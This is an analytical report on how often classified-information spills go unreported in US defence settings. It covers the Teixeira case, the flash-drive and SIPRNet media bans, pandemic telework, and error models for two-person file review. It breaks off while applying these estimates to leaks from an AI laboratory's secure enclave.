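- In September a colleague saw him copying from intelligence products onto a sticky note. He was told to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had done so. His supervisor and another member of the unit wrote a memorandum.
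- In October he asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer others, apparently using information he should not have looked up. A second memorandum followed.
- In January 2023 a colleague saw him viewing intelligence again, although he had twice been ordered to stop. This produced a third memorandum, and squadron leaders gave security officials a much milder version of events without showing them the memoranda.

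The share of these incidents that counts as reported depends on which records are used. Three of the four appear in the squadron's files, but none was fully reported to the proper security official. An auditor with only the security office's records would have seen one minor concern.

The inspector general gives several reasons why people did not report Teixeira's browsing to security officials. Some of those who knew most feared that the officials might "overreact". Others thought that telling a supervisor was enough, because official guidance was inconsistent. Many also believed that anyone with a clearance and an account on the classified network could read anything on it, so the browsing did not look like a violation to them.

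Slow disciplinary procedures may also have contributed. Teixeira was on federal duty, so any formal discipline had to go through a squadron in Maryland, which some witnesses said took extra time. Supervisors might therefore have preferred an informal memorandum. The friction account predicts the same behaviour for file transfers.

However, this case can't show what share of incidents people generally report. Investigators examined these incidents because a serious leak followed, and a unit that had reported the first one promptly might never have faced an inquiry. Reporting a colleague's suspicious behaviour is also different from reporting one's own misdirected e-mail.

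Some unreported suspicions also turn out to be wrong. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE watchdog finds no classified information leaked during 2022 NNSA meeting* (2023) describes a suspected disclosure of classified information at the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. Officials did not report it properly, but an inspector general later found no evidence that it had happened. A survey asking staff how many suspected spills they had failed to report would count false alarms like this one.

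### Why inspection coverage is not a multiplier

Two DCSA figures seem to offer a quick way to estimate the number of missing contractor spills. According to GAO, DCSA said in 2023 that it had the resources to carry out required oversight of only 25 to 30 per cent of the cleared industrial base. Dividing the roughly 480 spills of fiscal year 2025 by that share would give a total of 1,600 to 1,920.

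Contractors report most violations themselves, and they can report a spill in a year when no inspector visits. Scaling up all 480 spills to more than 1,600 is therefore wrong, because it assumes that DCSA discovered every spill in the facilities it oversaw and none anywhere else. If, for example, contractors had reported 430 of the spills and inspectors covering 27.5 per cent of facilities had found the other 50, scaling up only the inspectors' finds would give about 180, for a total of about 610.

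Even that adjustment is doubtful. DCSA first inspects the facilities it considers risky, so the others may have fewer spills each. But inspectors can't find every spill that a company has missed or hidden. The coverage figure also describes capacity in 2023, and DCSA completed over 1,000 more reviews in 2025 than in 2023. Another DCSA assessment from 2023 put coverage at 40 per cent.

DCSA officials also told GAO that they found 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year that a review was delayed. Compounded over three years, that would be 3 to 16 times as many, a range too wide to be very useful. More importantly, a facility with twice as many vulnerabilities need not have twice as many spills. A spill is a single event, while a vulnerability such as missing training or an inadequate plan for containing spills can last until somebody fixes it, so vulnerabilities naturally accumulate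 between reviews.

Delayed inspections could even reduce the number of recorded spills. If a company's reporting procedures deteriorate while no inspector visits, it may have more spills but report fewer of them.

### Estimating the missed total with two searches

A better method is to have two teams search the same mailboxes independently and compare their results. Suppose the first team finds 20 spills, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of all spills. Its 15 finds should therefore be about half the total, which gives 30:

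**Estimated total = first team's finds × second team's finds ÷ finds in common = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30**

Together the teams found 25 different spills, which leaves an estimated five that neither found. With numbers this small, chance can change the estimate a lot. If the lists had shared eight spills instead of ten, the estimated total would have risen from 30 to about 38.

The calculation assumes that a spill found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice some spills are much easier to find. Suppose there are really 40, of which 16 have classification markings and 24 do not:

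| | Marked | Unmarked | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual spills | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| First team finds | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Second team finds | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Both find | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Estimate | 16 | 24 | 30 if calculated from the totals |

The totals are the same as before, but both teams have missed 15 spills instead of five. Their results overlap heavily because both teams are good at finding marked messages. This overlap makes each search look more thorough than it was, so the estimate is too low. The same thing happens if the teams use the same search terms, or if one team sees the other's results and looks in the same places.

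Estimating marked and unmarked spills separately gives the correct total in this example, but the estimate for unmarked spills depends on a single spill that both teams found. Separate estimates also don't account for messages that neither team could recognise as classified. If the teams divide the work and avoid each other's messages, they find too few of the same spills and the estimate is too high.

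The Clinton reviews can't be used this way. The FBI's investigation followed from the work of the inspectors general, so the searches were not independent, and the same agencies decided what was classified. The State Department counted violations, not messages, and the published totals don't show how many findings the reviews had in common.

An agency could run the test with less work by using its own incident log as one of the two lists. If a search of some mailboxes found 15 spills and the log contained three of them, the recorded share would be about 20 per cent. The searchers would have to use an archive made before any clean-up, because technicians delete the spills that people report. A search of cleaned mailboxes would find only unreported spills, so the recorded share would appear to be zero.

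## Changes in transfer rules and what followed

A mailbox search can count spills but cannot show whether slow transfers caused them. Better evidence would come from a natural experiment, in which an outside event suddenly makes transfers harder or easier for some people, for reasons unrelated to their record of spills. The US military has had at least three since 2008: a ban on flash drives, a restriction on copying files from its Secret network, and the move to home working in 2020. If transfer friction causes spills, each should have pushed people towards whichever unauthorised routes stayed open.

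### The flash-drive ban of 2008

On 15 November 2008, US Strategic Command suspended the use of "memory sticks, thumb drives and camera flash memory cards" on NIPRNet, according to the memo quoted in BetaNews' *DoD responds to elderly worm by yanking removable media* (2008). The suspension was a response to malicious software, and IEEE Spectrum's *DoD Confirms Flash Drive Breached its IT Security in 2008* reports that the Defense Department later confirmed the infection came from a flash drive. Because the ban was not a response to spills, it is more useful as an experiment.

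The ban's scope is less certain. Shachtman (2008) reported in *Under Worm Assault, Military Bans Disks, USB Drives*, relying on an internal Army e-mail, that the ban also covered CDs and SIPRNet. If CDs remained available, people who had used flash drives could have switched to them.

There are signs that some did. Garamone (2010) wrote in *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans* that users had to find "alternative means" of moving data between machines, but he did not name them. At a March 2011 hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Pentagon intelligence official Thomas Ferguson said thumb drives had been shut off "for some time" when Chelsea Manning, then an Army private, copied Secret files to CDs (transcript in *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks*, 2012). So discs were in use in at least one war zone after the ban, though units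 there may have relied on them just as heavily before it.

The drives returned to use gradually. Strategic Command allowed limited use from 12 February 2010, but only in units that had put safeguards in place, and the U.S. Army's *Ban on USB devices in Army remains for now* told soldiers to wait until those safeguards were ready. As late as 30 June, U.S. Strategic Command's *Federal Times clarification* (2010) denied that the department had lifted the ban. Different return dates would allow a comparison of spills between units that had their drives back and units still waiting. However, the units that met the conditions first were probably better organised and might have had fewer spills anyway.

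The Navy counted 52 incidents in the year to 30 September 2008, which ended about six weeks before the ban. They included a spill by flash drive, a route the ban would soon close. The count is a good baseline, but the Navy has not published a figure for the period after the ban. The clean-up would also complicate any comparison, because technicians were working through infected machines until early 2010 and could have found old classified files, which would have raised the count without any change in users' behaviour.

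### The Secret network after WikiLeaks

In late July 2010 WikiLeaks released thousands of classified documents about the war in Afghanistan, the first of several mass releases of files Manning had copied. In a memo of 28 November, quoted by eWeek, the Pentagon ordered technicians to disable writing to removable media on all classified computers as a "temporary technical solution". On 3 December the Air Force told its personnel to stop using removable media on SIPRNet immediately or risk a court martial, as UPI (2010) reported, and the other services issued similar orders.

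The Air Force order and the Army notice of that month both state that unauthorised transfers "routinely occur" on classified networks. The identical wording suggests a common source, so the two documents should count as one piece of evidence.

According to CBS News, the order also warned that the ban would make it harder for users to transfer data for operational needs, which could delay missions. In *Military Bans Disks, Threatens Courts-Martial to Stop New Leaks* (Shachtman, 2010), a military source said that many classified computers were off the network or had slow connections, so a disc was often the easiest way to move a file. For these users, the ban also affected transfers between two classified machines, which are not crossings.

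According to *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011), the department had disabled writing on all but about 12 per cent of SIPRNet machines by March 2011. Teresa Takai was then the department's chief information officer. The exempt machines kept the ability to write "for operational reasons", under strict controls such as designated kiosks that needed two people to operate. Serbu reported that all the exempt machines were at such kiosks, but the written statement gives kiosks only as an example.

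### What the exemption rate shows

Exempting 12 per cent of machines shows that the department had work it was not willing to stop. SIPRNet had 400,000 to 500,000 users at about 2,000 locations, so one machine per user would mean 48,000 to 60,000 exemptions, an average of 24 to 30 per location. The real number was probably lower because people often share classified terminals.

Most of the exempt machines were in deployed areas. Ferguson told the senators that many sites in the United States had closed their media ports a decade or more earlier, while commanders in war zones had left them open for speed. "We took that risk", he said. The rule was loosest where the work was most urgent, both before and after WikiLeaks. This is some evidence that strict boundaries give way under pressure, although here officials openly relaxed the boundary, so users did not have to break it.

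The exemption rate doesn't show that exempt users spilled more. If they made all the disc transfers, they would also cause all the disc spills, however careful they were. With a second person present and software recording each write, they might well have had fewer spills per transfer than before. The rate also leaves out offices that needed an exemption and did not get one.

Ferguson told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that kiosks and the two-person rule let staff "move at the same speed", but gave no transfer times. His claim need not contradict the Air Force's warning, which concerned a complete halt, and kiosks may have restored much of the lost speed.

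But a kiosk that is fast on an ordinary day can be very slow on a busy one. Suppose a kiosk is open around the clock and a transfer takes 15 minutes on average, so it can handle four an hour. If three people an hour arrive at random and transfer times vary widely, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 45 minutes. If arrivals rise by a fifth, to 3.6 an hour, the wait triples to two hours and 15 minutes. People are most likely to look for another route on busy days, and an average taken over a quiet month would not include those waits.

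### What else changed after WikiLeaks

With writing to disc disabled, someone in a hurry could still retype a paragraph or scan a printed page. The friction account therefore predicts fewer spills by disc and more by typing and scanning. The published counts are not detailed enough to test this, because none breaks down spills by route for the years before and after 2010.

A simple total for those years would be hard to interpret because so much else was changing:

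- The department was installing software that reported every write to removable media and every blocked attempt. Shachtman put its coverage at about 60 per cent of military machines in December 2010, and the department planned to finish installing it on SIPRNet in June 2011. Going from 60 to 100 per cent would increase the number of logged attempts by two-thirds even if users did nothing differently.
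- Strategic Command and the new US Cyber Command were watching SIPRNet for unusual behaviour. Takai and Ferguson said that simply knowing about the monitoring would deter "willful mischief", as the Federation of American Scientists (2012) reported. Monitoring could therefore have reduced deliberate shortcuts while revealing more of those that remained.
- The State Department withdrew its database of diplomatic cables from SIPRNet, which left less material there to spill.
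- Staff who read the leaked files on unclassified computers could have raised the count, since this too could count as a spill.

The older closures in the United States would help separate these effects. Transfers would have changed little in December 2010 at a site that had blocked its ports years earlier, but the site would still have had the new monitoring and the same news stories. If typed and scanned spills rose much more in units that had just lost their disc drives than at those sites, friction would be a likely reason.

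### Home working in 2020

In March 2020, much of the department began working from home because of the pandemic, and most people had no classified terminal there. The DoD Office of Inspector General surveyed staff that August for its *Evaluation of Access to Department of Defense Information Technology and Communications* (2021). Of the 269,282 people invited, 56,057 responded (20.8 per cent).

Among the teleworkers, 6,694 said they needed classified information for a significant part of their work, of whom 848 could reach it from outside the office and 5,845 could not. Those who could not had to travel to work before they could make an approved transfer, which is a far greater burden than a queue at a kiosk. Many accepted that burden, with 4,755 respondents giving the need for classified information or systems as a reason they teleworked only part of the time.

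The survey also asked whether respondents had used tools that their own organisations had not provided, and 6,906 people, 15 per cent of those who answered, said they had. A lack of tools does not fully explain this, because 65 per cent of the people who used outside video services also said they had been given all the applications they needed. The most common reasons for using outside tools were that the department's computers or networks were too slow and that working together was easier elsewhere. This is good evidence that people leave an approved channel because it is slow, even when they have access to it, although some were following a supervisor's instructions.

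Teleworkers also broke the rules on equipment. The department allowed staff to connect their own monitors and keyboards to government laptops but specifically excluded personal printers. About a fifth of the teleworkers, 9,666 people, still used their own printers for official work, and only 642 had used a government printer at home.

None of these answers shows that anyone spilled classified information. The published totals do not show how many of the 5,845 people cut off from classified systems also used outside tools. If they did so at the same rate as everyone else, about 880 people in the sample would have done both. A spill in a video call would also be harder to detect than one in an e-mail, because a conversation may leave no copy.

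Two audits from the period examined network security rather than spills. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Actions Taken to Protect DoD Information* (2023) examined whether the new collaboration tools exposed networks to attack, and found that four of nine organisations had skipped required steps before deploying them. The same office's *Audit of Maintaining Cybersecurity in the Coronavirus Disease–2019 Telework Environment* (2021) examined network protections and found staff working from home without the required agreements or training, partly because some supervisors were "overwhelmed with other duties", according to HSToday's *OIG DoD Components Did Not Consistently Implement Cybersecurity Controls in Telework Shift*. That finding shows busy managers letting a security procedure lapse, but it concerns only paperwork. A better source on spills would be the messages on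 Commercial Virtual Remote, the temporary chat and video service that the department closed in June 2021, if the department kept them.

Network access during the pandemic differed between organisations, which allows a useful comparison. At the Defense Contract Management Agency, only 4,000 of 9,200 teleworkers could connect to the network at first, and all of them could by July. At the Defense Logistics Agency, 83 per cent of respondents had minor problems or none in the first two weeks. If poor access drives people to unapproved tools and causes spills there, the Defense Contract Management Agency should have had unusually many spills in the spring and fewer afterwards. Monthly spill counts from the two agencies would be a reasonable test, although their work differs and both had much other disruption.

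### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Two later changes should have opposite effects on spillage. The faster transfer route that DISA announced in June 2025 made approved transfers easier, so people who can use it should cause fewer spills by going around the approved process. GenAI.mil, which opened that December, made unclassified networks more attractive to use but did not speed up approved transfers to them. It could increase spills, especially those in which someone types classified information into an unclassified system.

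The contractor count for fiscal year 2025 ended on 30 September 2025, so it covers only the first few months of the faster route and none of GenAI.mil. An effect of the chatbot could appear in the fiscal 2026 count at the earliest. Even then, the contractor figures would be a poor guide because they generally leave out incidents at military sites.

Changes to training could also affect both how often people spill and how often they recognise a spill. The department's acting chief information officer rejected adding the risks of outside messaging services to annual cyber training. If the department adds them later, a rise in reports might only mean that more people know what to report.

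### A before-and-after test

A proper test would need four figures from each base or office, for several months before and after a rule change:

- Approved crossings, from the logs of kiosks and guards.
- Requests that reviewers refused or delayed, or that users withdrew, with the waiting time for each.
- Spills by route, with typing and scanning counted separately from discs and e-mailed files.
- The recorded share, estimated by searching a sample of archived mailboxes in each period.

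The rule should also take effect at different dates in different places, preferably in an order drawn by lot. Units still under the old rule then show what would have happened without the change. In this invented example, one group of bases loses its disc drives six months before the other:

| | Disc spills | Typed or scanned spills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, old rule | 12 | 20 | 32 |
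| First group, next six months, new rule | 2 | 34 | 36 |
| Second group, old rule | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Second group, next six months, still old rule | 13 | 25 | 38 |

Typed and scanned spills rose by 14 in the first group. They also rose by five in the second, perhaps because everyone was busier, so the new rule accounts for nine of the 14. By the same reasoning, the rule prevented 11 disc spills, for a net reduction of two. A manager who looked only at the totals would miss the nine spills that happened because people switched to typing and scanning.

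Chance could easily produce a difference of nine with numbers this small. If spills occur independently, the standard deviation of the difference is about ten, so a convincing test would need roughly five times as many spills, or about 640 a year under the old rule. That is more than all the cleared contractors' spills in fiscal 2025 and 12 times the Navy's 52 incidents in 2008. Only a record covering most of the department would be large enough.

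The department may already have part of the data. Its software reported each permitted write and blocked attempt, so the logs from 2011 could be used to estimate roughly how many disc transfers were made and how many people tried to make one and failed. Logs from the first weeks after a machine lost write access would be the most informative, because users soon learn that the drive does not work and stop trying.

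## Time pressure and error in experiments and error models

How fairly busy periods test the friction account depends on how much time pressure raises reviewers' error rate. If it raises the rate only slightly, a sharp rise in spills per crossing during a busy month would suggest that people were taking shortcuts, but if it raises the rate tenfold, honest mistakes could explain the whole increase.

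### Experiments on hurry, interruption and fatigue

In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) searched some 25,000 papers, abstracts and web sources for studies that measured errors under such conditions, and kept 180 papers. They were updating HEART (the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which Williams proposed in 1985 and which safety engineers use to estimate how often people make mistakes. A paper qualified only if it had at least ten participants per condition, participants who were representative of working people, and usable data on errors.

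They used these papers to confirm or revise HEART's multipliers. A multiplier is the largest factor by which a condition should raise a task's error rate. The examples in the last column below are hypothetical.

| Condition | Multiplier | Possible example in a file transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity with the task | 17 | A newly trained user's first transfer |
| Shortage of time | 11 | A briefing that starts in ten minutes |
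| Interruption or distraction | 4 | Telephone calls during a review |
| Inconsistent displays or procedures | 3 | Two classification guides that use a term differently |
| Time of day | 2.4 | A review at 3 a.m. instead of 4 p.m. |
| High emotional stress | 2 | A crisis in which lives are at risk |
| Boredom | 1.4 | The 200th harmless file of the week |
| Lost sleep | 1.2 per 24 hours | A reviewer awake for 48 hours (1.44) |

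The multiplier for unfamiliarity complicates any before-and-after test of a transfer rule. A new rule makes the task unfamiliar to everyone for a while, so spills could rise in the first months even if nobody tried to get around the rule.

Bell and Williams left 32 multipliers unchanged, including the multiplier of 11 for shortage of time, either because newer studies supported them or because nothing contradicted them. They do not say which reason applies to time pressure, how many of the 180 papers dealt with it, or what the participants were doing, so how well the figure fits someone reading a file for classified passages is uncertain.

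Most of the studies described involve settings very different from a cleared office. Rosenbloom and colleagues, for example, found that learner drivers were 1.29 times as likely to fail their test when another candidate was present. A two-person transfer station also has a second person present, but that person is there to help catch mistakes. Results for emotional stress ranged from almost no effect (a ratio of 1.02) to 2.2 times as many errors among more anxious people.

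*Unintentional Insider Threat*, a 2014 conference paper by Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, mainly from Carnegie Mellon University, summarises some research that is closer to office work. People with a heavy e-mail load were more likely to respond to phishing messages, which trick the reader into giving something away. Across several studies, between 3 and 11 per cent of people responded. A busy officer also handles e-mail in a hurry, but phishing messages come from outside and are designed to deceive, whereas the officer has to notice something in his own message. The percentages therefore can't serve as an error rate for spills.

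Greitzer and colleagues also cite work by Lehner and others on team decisions, in which time pressure harmed the performance of even well-trained people. If that holds for file reviews, the training a "knowledgeable user" receives would not remove the problem.

A more direct experiment would be fairly cheap and wouldn't require anyone to have a clearance. Researchers could invent a classification guide, plant passages it forbids in ordinary office files, and randomly give reviewers either plenty of time or too little. If reviewers missed 5 per cent of the passages with plenty of time and 10 per cent in a hurry, about 435 passages in each condition would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. More passages would be needed if some reviewers were much better than others.

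### Los Alamos and Carnegie Mellon on security incidents

Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to apply this kind of safety research to security. According to EFCOG's *Enhance Security Through Human Error Reduction* (2005), a note circulated among contractors that run US Energy Department sites, the laboratory was still having an unacceptable number of security incidents despite discipline, training and temporary halts to work. The note gives no counts, but it is some evidence that penalties alone do little. In fiscal year 2002 the laboratory set up a programme called ESTHER to look for the working conditions behind people's errors.

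*Using safety tools to improve security* (2003) reports on a laboratory team's review of more than 100 security incidents. The review suggests that errors induced by working conditions contribute to such incidents. The abstract gives no rates.

Even a complete breakdown of those incidents would not show how much hurry matters without a comparison with uneventful work. Suppose staff were in a hurry in 60 of 100 incidents. If they were also in a hurry during 60 per cent of all their work, hurry made no difference. If they were in a hurry during only 20 per cent of it, their incident rate was six times as high when they hurried as when they did not.

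EFCOG also estimates that errors account for 60 to 80 per cent of security incidents, but it took this figure from safety accidents, reasoning that the circumstances are similar and so the shares probably are too. Nobody had counted the security cases, and EFCOG concedes that incident reports typically contained data about consequences and little about behaviour. The Air Force's tracker also contains little about behaviour.

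Los Alamos then developed interactive scenarios to teach inquiry officials to look for the conditions behind an error (Greitzer, Pond and Jannotta, 2004, *Scenario-Based Training on Human Errors Contributing to Security Incidents*). This training should improve the officials' reports, but it also makes the reports harder to compare over time, because officials who have learned to ask about deadlines will probably record them more often.

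For the Carnegie Mellon paper, Greitzer, Strozer and their co-authors collected 35 incidents in which insiders caused harm without meaning to, from public sources and the university's own database. Accidental disclosures made up 49 per cent, lost or stolen portable equipment 28 per cent, malicious software or other outside attacks 17 per cent, and paper records 6 per cent. E-mail was the route in seven of the 35 incidents (20 per cent).

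The paper's list of causes, however, comes from earlier literature. It takes "job pressure" and "time factors" from a 2003 magazine article by Pond and Leifheit. The case figures don't show how many of the seven e-mail incidents happened under pressure, and the paper calls its results preliminary. Seven cases would also be too few to estimate the share well, because if four involved a deadline, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 20 to 90 per cent.

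### Estimating one reviewer's errors with HEART

HEART combines a basic error rate for a task with the conditions under which somebody performs it:

**Error probability = base rate × [(multiplier − 1) × assessed share + 1]**

The analyst takes the base rate from one of nine general task types. The assessed share is the analyst's judgement, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), of how much of a condition's full effect is present.

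Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer with plenty of time misses the classified passage in three of every 1,000 files that contain one, a base rate of 0.003. If a deadline is approaching and an analyst judges the shortage of time to be 40 per cent of the worst case, the error probability becomes 0.003 × [(11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1] = 0.015, five times the base rate. An analyst who judged the shortage to be 20 per cent would get 0.009, and one who judged it to be 60 per cent would get 0.021.

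When several conditions apply at once, HEART multiplies their effects. If the analyst judges that frequent telephone calls have half the full effect of interruption, the error rate rises by another factor of 2.5, to 0.0375. But if the callers are all asking when the file will be ready, the calls are part of the deadline pressure, and the analyst may have counted that pressure twice.

The choice of base rate can matter even more than the deadline. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, gives 0.16 as HEART's average failure probability for a complex task needing a high level of comprehension and skill. Reading a short text file for a few known code words is surely easier, but judging whether several unclassified facts add up to a secret would fit that description well. With the same deadline, the failure probability would be 0.8, so the reviewer would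 miss four out of five such cases. Under the worst time pressure the formula gives 1.76, which analysts treat as 1 because a probability cannot be higher.

These multipliers weaken one of the better tests of the friction account. In the invented organisation described earlier, spills per crossing rose by a factor of about 2.6 when people began to leave the approved route. According to HEART, a shortage of time at only 16 per cent of its worst level would raise error rates by the same factor, even if nobody took a shortcut. A rise of that size in the overall rate would not show whether people were leaving the approved route or making more errors under time pressure, although a breakdown by route still might.

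Friction can also cause some of the honest mistakes. If a file needed for a noon briefing waits two hours for a reviewer, the wait uses up time the reviewer needed to check it. The resulting spill would look like carelessness during an approved transfer, although a shorter queue might have prevented it.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Two reviewers who each miss one classified passage in ten will both miss as few as one in 100 (0.1 × 0.1) only if the second is no more likely than usual to miss a passage that the first has missed.

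A second reviewer is often more likely to miss classified material if the first reviewer missed it. Both may rely on the same outdated guide or fail to open the same hidden layer in a slide. Most of the classified messages in the Clinton review had no markings, and a paragraph that looks harmless to one experienced person will often look harmless to another. The second reviewer may also read less carefully because a trusted colleague has already approved the file.

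THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, allows for this. Swain and Guttmann published it in a 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that its five equations all have the same form:

**Second reviewer's miss probability = dependence + (1 − dependence) × usual miss probability**

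This is the probability that the second reviewer misses a passage when the first has already missed it. Dependence runs from 0, when the first miss makes no difference, to 1, when a second miss is certain. With a usual miss probability of 0.1 for each reviewer, the results are:

| Level of dependence | Value | Second misses what the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
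| Low | 1/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.100 |

High dependence makes a joint miss 5.5 times as likely as it would be with independent reviewers. The second reviewer still helps, but catches 45 per cent of what the first missed instead of 90 per cent.

An analyst chooses the level of dependence based on how closely related the two tasks are and how close together they are in space and time. If two colleagues check the same file on the same screen within ten minutes, an analyst would probably rate their checks as highly dependent.

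Yang and Park found no documented basis for the values 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2, although engineers have used them for over four decades and the handbook recommended revising them. Yang and Park estimated dependence from errors that student operators made while raising the power of a simulated reactor. Across eight pairs of actions, dependence averaged 0.54 and ranged from about 0.2 to 1.

The average is close to THERP's "high" value but supports it only weakly. Each estimate comes from only 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in one or two of them. Since the first action never failed more than five times, a single joint failure was enough to give a value of about 0.2. Pairs that never failed together would have had a value of zero, but none of the eight pairs were like this.

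Each student in the experiment performed both actions, so the results concern one person's successive errors. They don't show how often a colleague would repeat someone else's mistake.

In their preliminary analysis, dependence was 26 percentage points lower when the two actions took place in different areas of the display. A second reviewer might similarly catch more by reading a printed copy while the first reads the screen, preferably without knowing what the first concluded. However, the six factors in the analysis explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in dependence, so the idea would need testing with real reviewers.

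### A two-person review of a file leaving SIPRNet

HEART can supply an error rate for each person in the two-person check that Colantuono and Womack recommended, and THERP can combine the two rates.

Take the reviewer whose miss probability is 0.003 on a quiet day and 0.015 on a busy one, and suppose a colleague has the same rates. Of 1,000 files that contain a classified passage, the following numbers would get through:

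| | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 3 | 15 |
| Two reviewers, zero dependence | 0.009 | 0.2 |
| Two reviewers, low dependence | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| Two reviewers, high dependence | 1.5 | 7.6 |

On a busy day, an independent second reviewer would almost eliminate the spills, but a highly dependent one would only halve them. The first reviewer and a highly dependent second reviewer would together do worse than one person working alone on a quiet day. If the second reviewer would be highly dependent, an organisation might do better to ease the first reviewer's deadline instead.

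Pressure could also increase dependence, since a hurried colleague has more reason to trust someone else's check. If dependence is low on quiet days and high on busy ones, the number getting through rises about 48-fold, from 0.16 to 7.6, although each person alone is only five times as likely to miss something. Neither model predicts this change in dependence, so the analyst would have to assume it. But the example shows how a two-person rule could have an excellent record for months and then fail repeatedly during a crisis.

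The table covers only files that contain something classified. If one file in 50 did, the highly dependent pair on a busy day would allow about 1.5 spills per 10,000 transfers. Most organisations would need years of records to estimate a rate that low.

### How far to trust the numbers

Both models come from settings that fit this purpose poorly. THERP's handbook concentrates on nuclear plants, where operators set switches and respond to alarms. These tasks usually have a clear correct result, and an instrument often shows quickly if something has gone wrong. A reviewer who misses a Secret paragraph may never find out, and two qualified people can disagree about whether the paragraph was Secret.

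Bell and Williams argue that HEART applies beyond nuclear plants. Analysts have also used it in rail, aviation, offshore engineering and healthcare, including for data-entry errors in radiotherapy, which are at least a little like errors in office work. Validation studies have found that its estimates broadly correlate with known data.

Expert judgement remains important. To set each multiplier, Bell and Williams looked at how the experimental results clustered, estimated the worst case and decided what to do about outliers. HPOG notes that every technique of this kind needs some expert judgement, even those that start from data. Williams devised HEART, and his company co-funded the review, so readers might want confirmation from someone with less of a stake in it.

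Newer methods have reduced this problem but not removed it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) designed one partly to make different analysts' results more consistent, but a panel of experts estimated its error probabilities. The NRC says the tables of published human-error data it later compiled cover combined conditions and dependence between tasks. Analysts use its latest model of dependence to examine how a first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. This seems better for file reviews than choosing one of five levels of dependence, because an analyst could consider whether the second reviewer knows of the first one's approval.

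The best defence of HEART is that it ranks risks better than it measures them. Bell and Williams argue that any doubts about the multipliers concern their size, not whether the conditions matter or which matter more. A security manager with a limited budget could reasonably follow the ranking and prioritise giving reviewers more time over making their work less boring.

Even the ranking depends on circumstances, because the multipliers describe worst cases. A mild deadline at a tenth of the full effect doubles the error rate, while constant interruptions at full effect quadruple it, so in an office with both, the interruptions would be the bigger problem. The ranking also doesn't provide the error rate missing from the formula for reported spills. To measure that rate, somebody would have to plant test passages in real transfers and count how many the reviewers miss.

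### Honest mistakes and decisions to skip the review

HEART and THERP estimate how often people fail at a task they are attempting, not how often they choose to bypass it, as when a planner burns an unauthorised disc or retypes a paragraph to avoid the queue.

*Contributors to Human Errors and Breaches in National Security Applications*, a 2002 Los Alamos paper, distinguishes errors, such as slips and lapses, from "breaches", which are deliberate departures from a required procedure by people who intend no harm to security. The explanation that attributes spillage to transfer friction is mainly about breaches.

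The two may still have common causes. *Error-Based Accidents and Security Incidents in Nuclear Materials Management* (2005) reports that similar working conditions underlie both, though the published abstract gives no figures. If a deadline makes reviewers miss more and leads other people to avoid review, both kinds of spill will increase at the same time.

HEART includes one condition that sounds like transfer friction, a conflict between short-term and long-term objectives. Bell and Williams give the example of a "quick fix" that puts off the main problem, and say nobody has studied the effect systematically. Even with a reliable multiplier, an analyst could use HEART to estimate how much more often a distracted or conflicted person gets the task wrong, but would need a separate estimate of how many people skip it.

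Some behaviour falls between a mistake and a breach. People under a heavy mental workload tend to lower their standards and skip security steps, even critical ones, according to research summarised by Greitzer, Strozer and their co-authors. A reviewer might approve a briefing after reading the visible slides without ungrouping the objects underneath. The log would show an approved transfer with two signatures, and an investigator could easily record the spill as an oversight.

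A second reviewer can do more harm than good if the extra wait makes people even slightly more likely to skip review. On the busy day in the table, one reviewer lets through 15 of 1,000 files with classified passages, and a highly dependent second reviewer catches about seven of those. If the wait leads people to send eight of the 1,000 without any review, the benefit is canceled. With a fully independent second reviewer, it would take 15 unreviewed files to cancel the benefit.

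These thresholds assume that people who skip the review catch nothing themselves. If they read their own files first and caught half the classified passages, the thresholds would roughly double, to about 15 and 30 in 1,000. A two-person station with the only working disc drive avoids part of the problem because nobody can use the drive alone, but people can still retype the paragraph.

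## Estimating leakage from an AI laboratory's enclave

AI laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, are starting to plan boundaries as strict as the one around SIPRNet. A laboratory would put its most valuable material in an enclave, a sealed part of its network with tightly limited routes out. Staff would still use e-mail, chat and the internet outside the enclave, so some of that material would eventually end up there by mistake. The military record can be used to estimate roughly how often this would happen. A "spill" here is the same kind of event as before, but involves the laboratory's secrets instead of classified information.

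### What goes in and what has to come out

The main asset is a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the laboratory's safeguards. The enclave would also hold training code, unpublished findings, and the keys to other systems.

Findings are the hardest of these to confine. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some take only a few sentences to explain (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND, 2026).

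Staff would still need to take things out every day. Suppose a researcher training a model inside the enclave needs a plot for a meeting with colleagues who have no access, an error log for the chip supplier, test results for a published safety report, and a code fix for a shared software library. She has a legitimate reason to take out all four, but the plot's title might name an unpublished training method, the log might contain a key, and a comment in the code might explain why the laboratory made the change.

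| Material | Illustrative size | Does it need to leave? | Likely accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | Rarely | Misconfigured storage, a forgotten copy, a lost key |
| Training code | Megabytes | In part, as fixes | A fix that includes too much of the surrounding code |
| Research findings | A sentence to a few pages | Often, within plots and results | A detail nobody noticed, or a conversation |
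| Keys | Under 100 bytes | No | A key left in a log or a piece of code |

### Why spill rates hardly apply to weights

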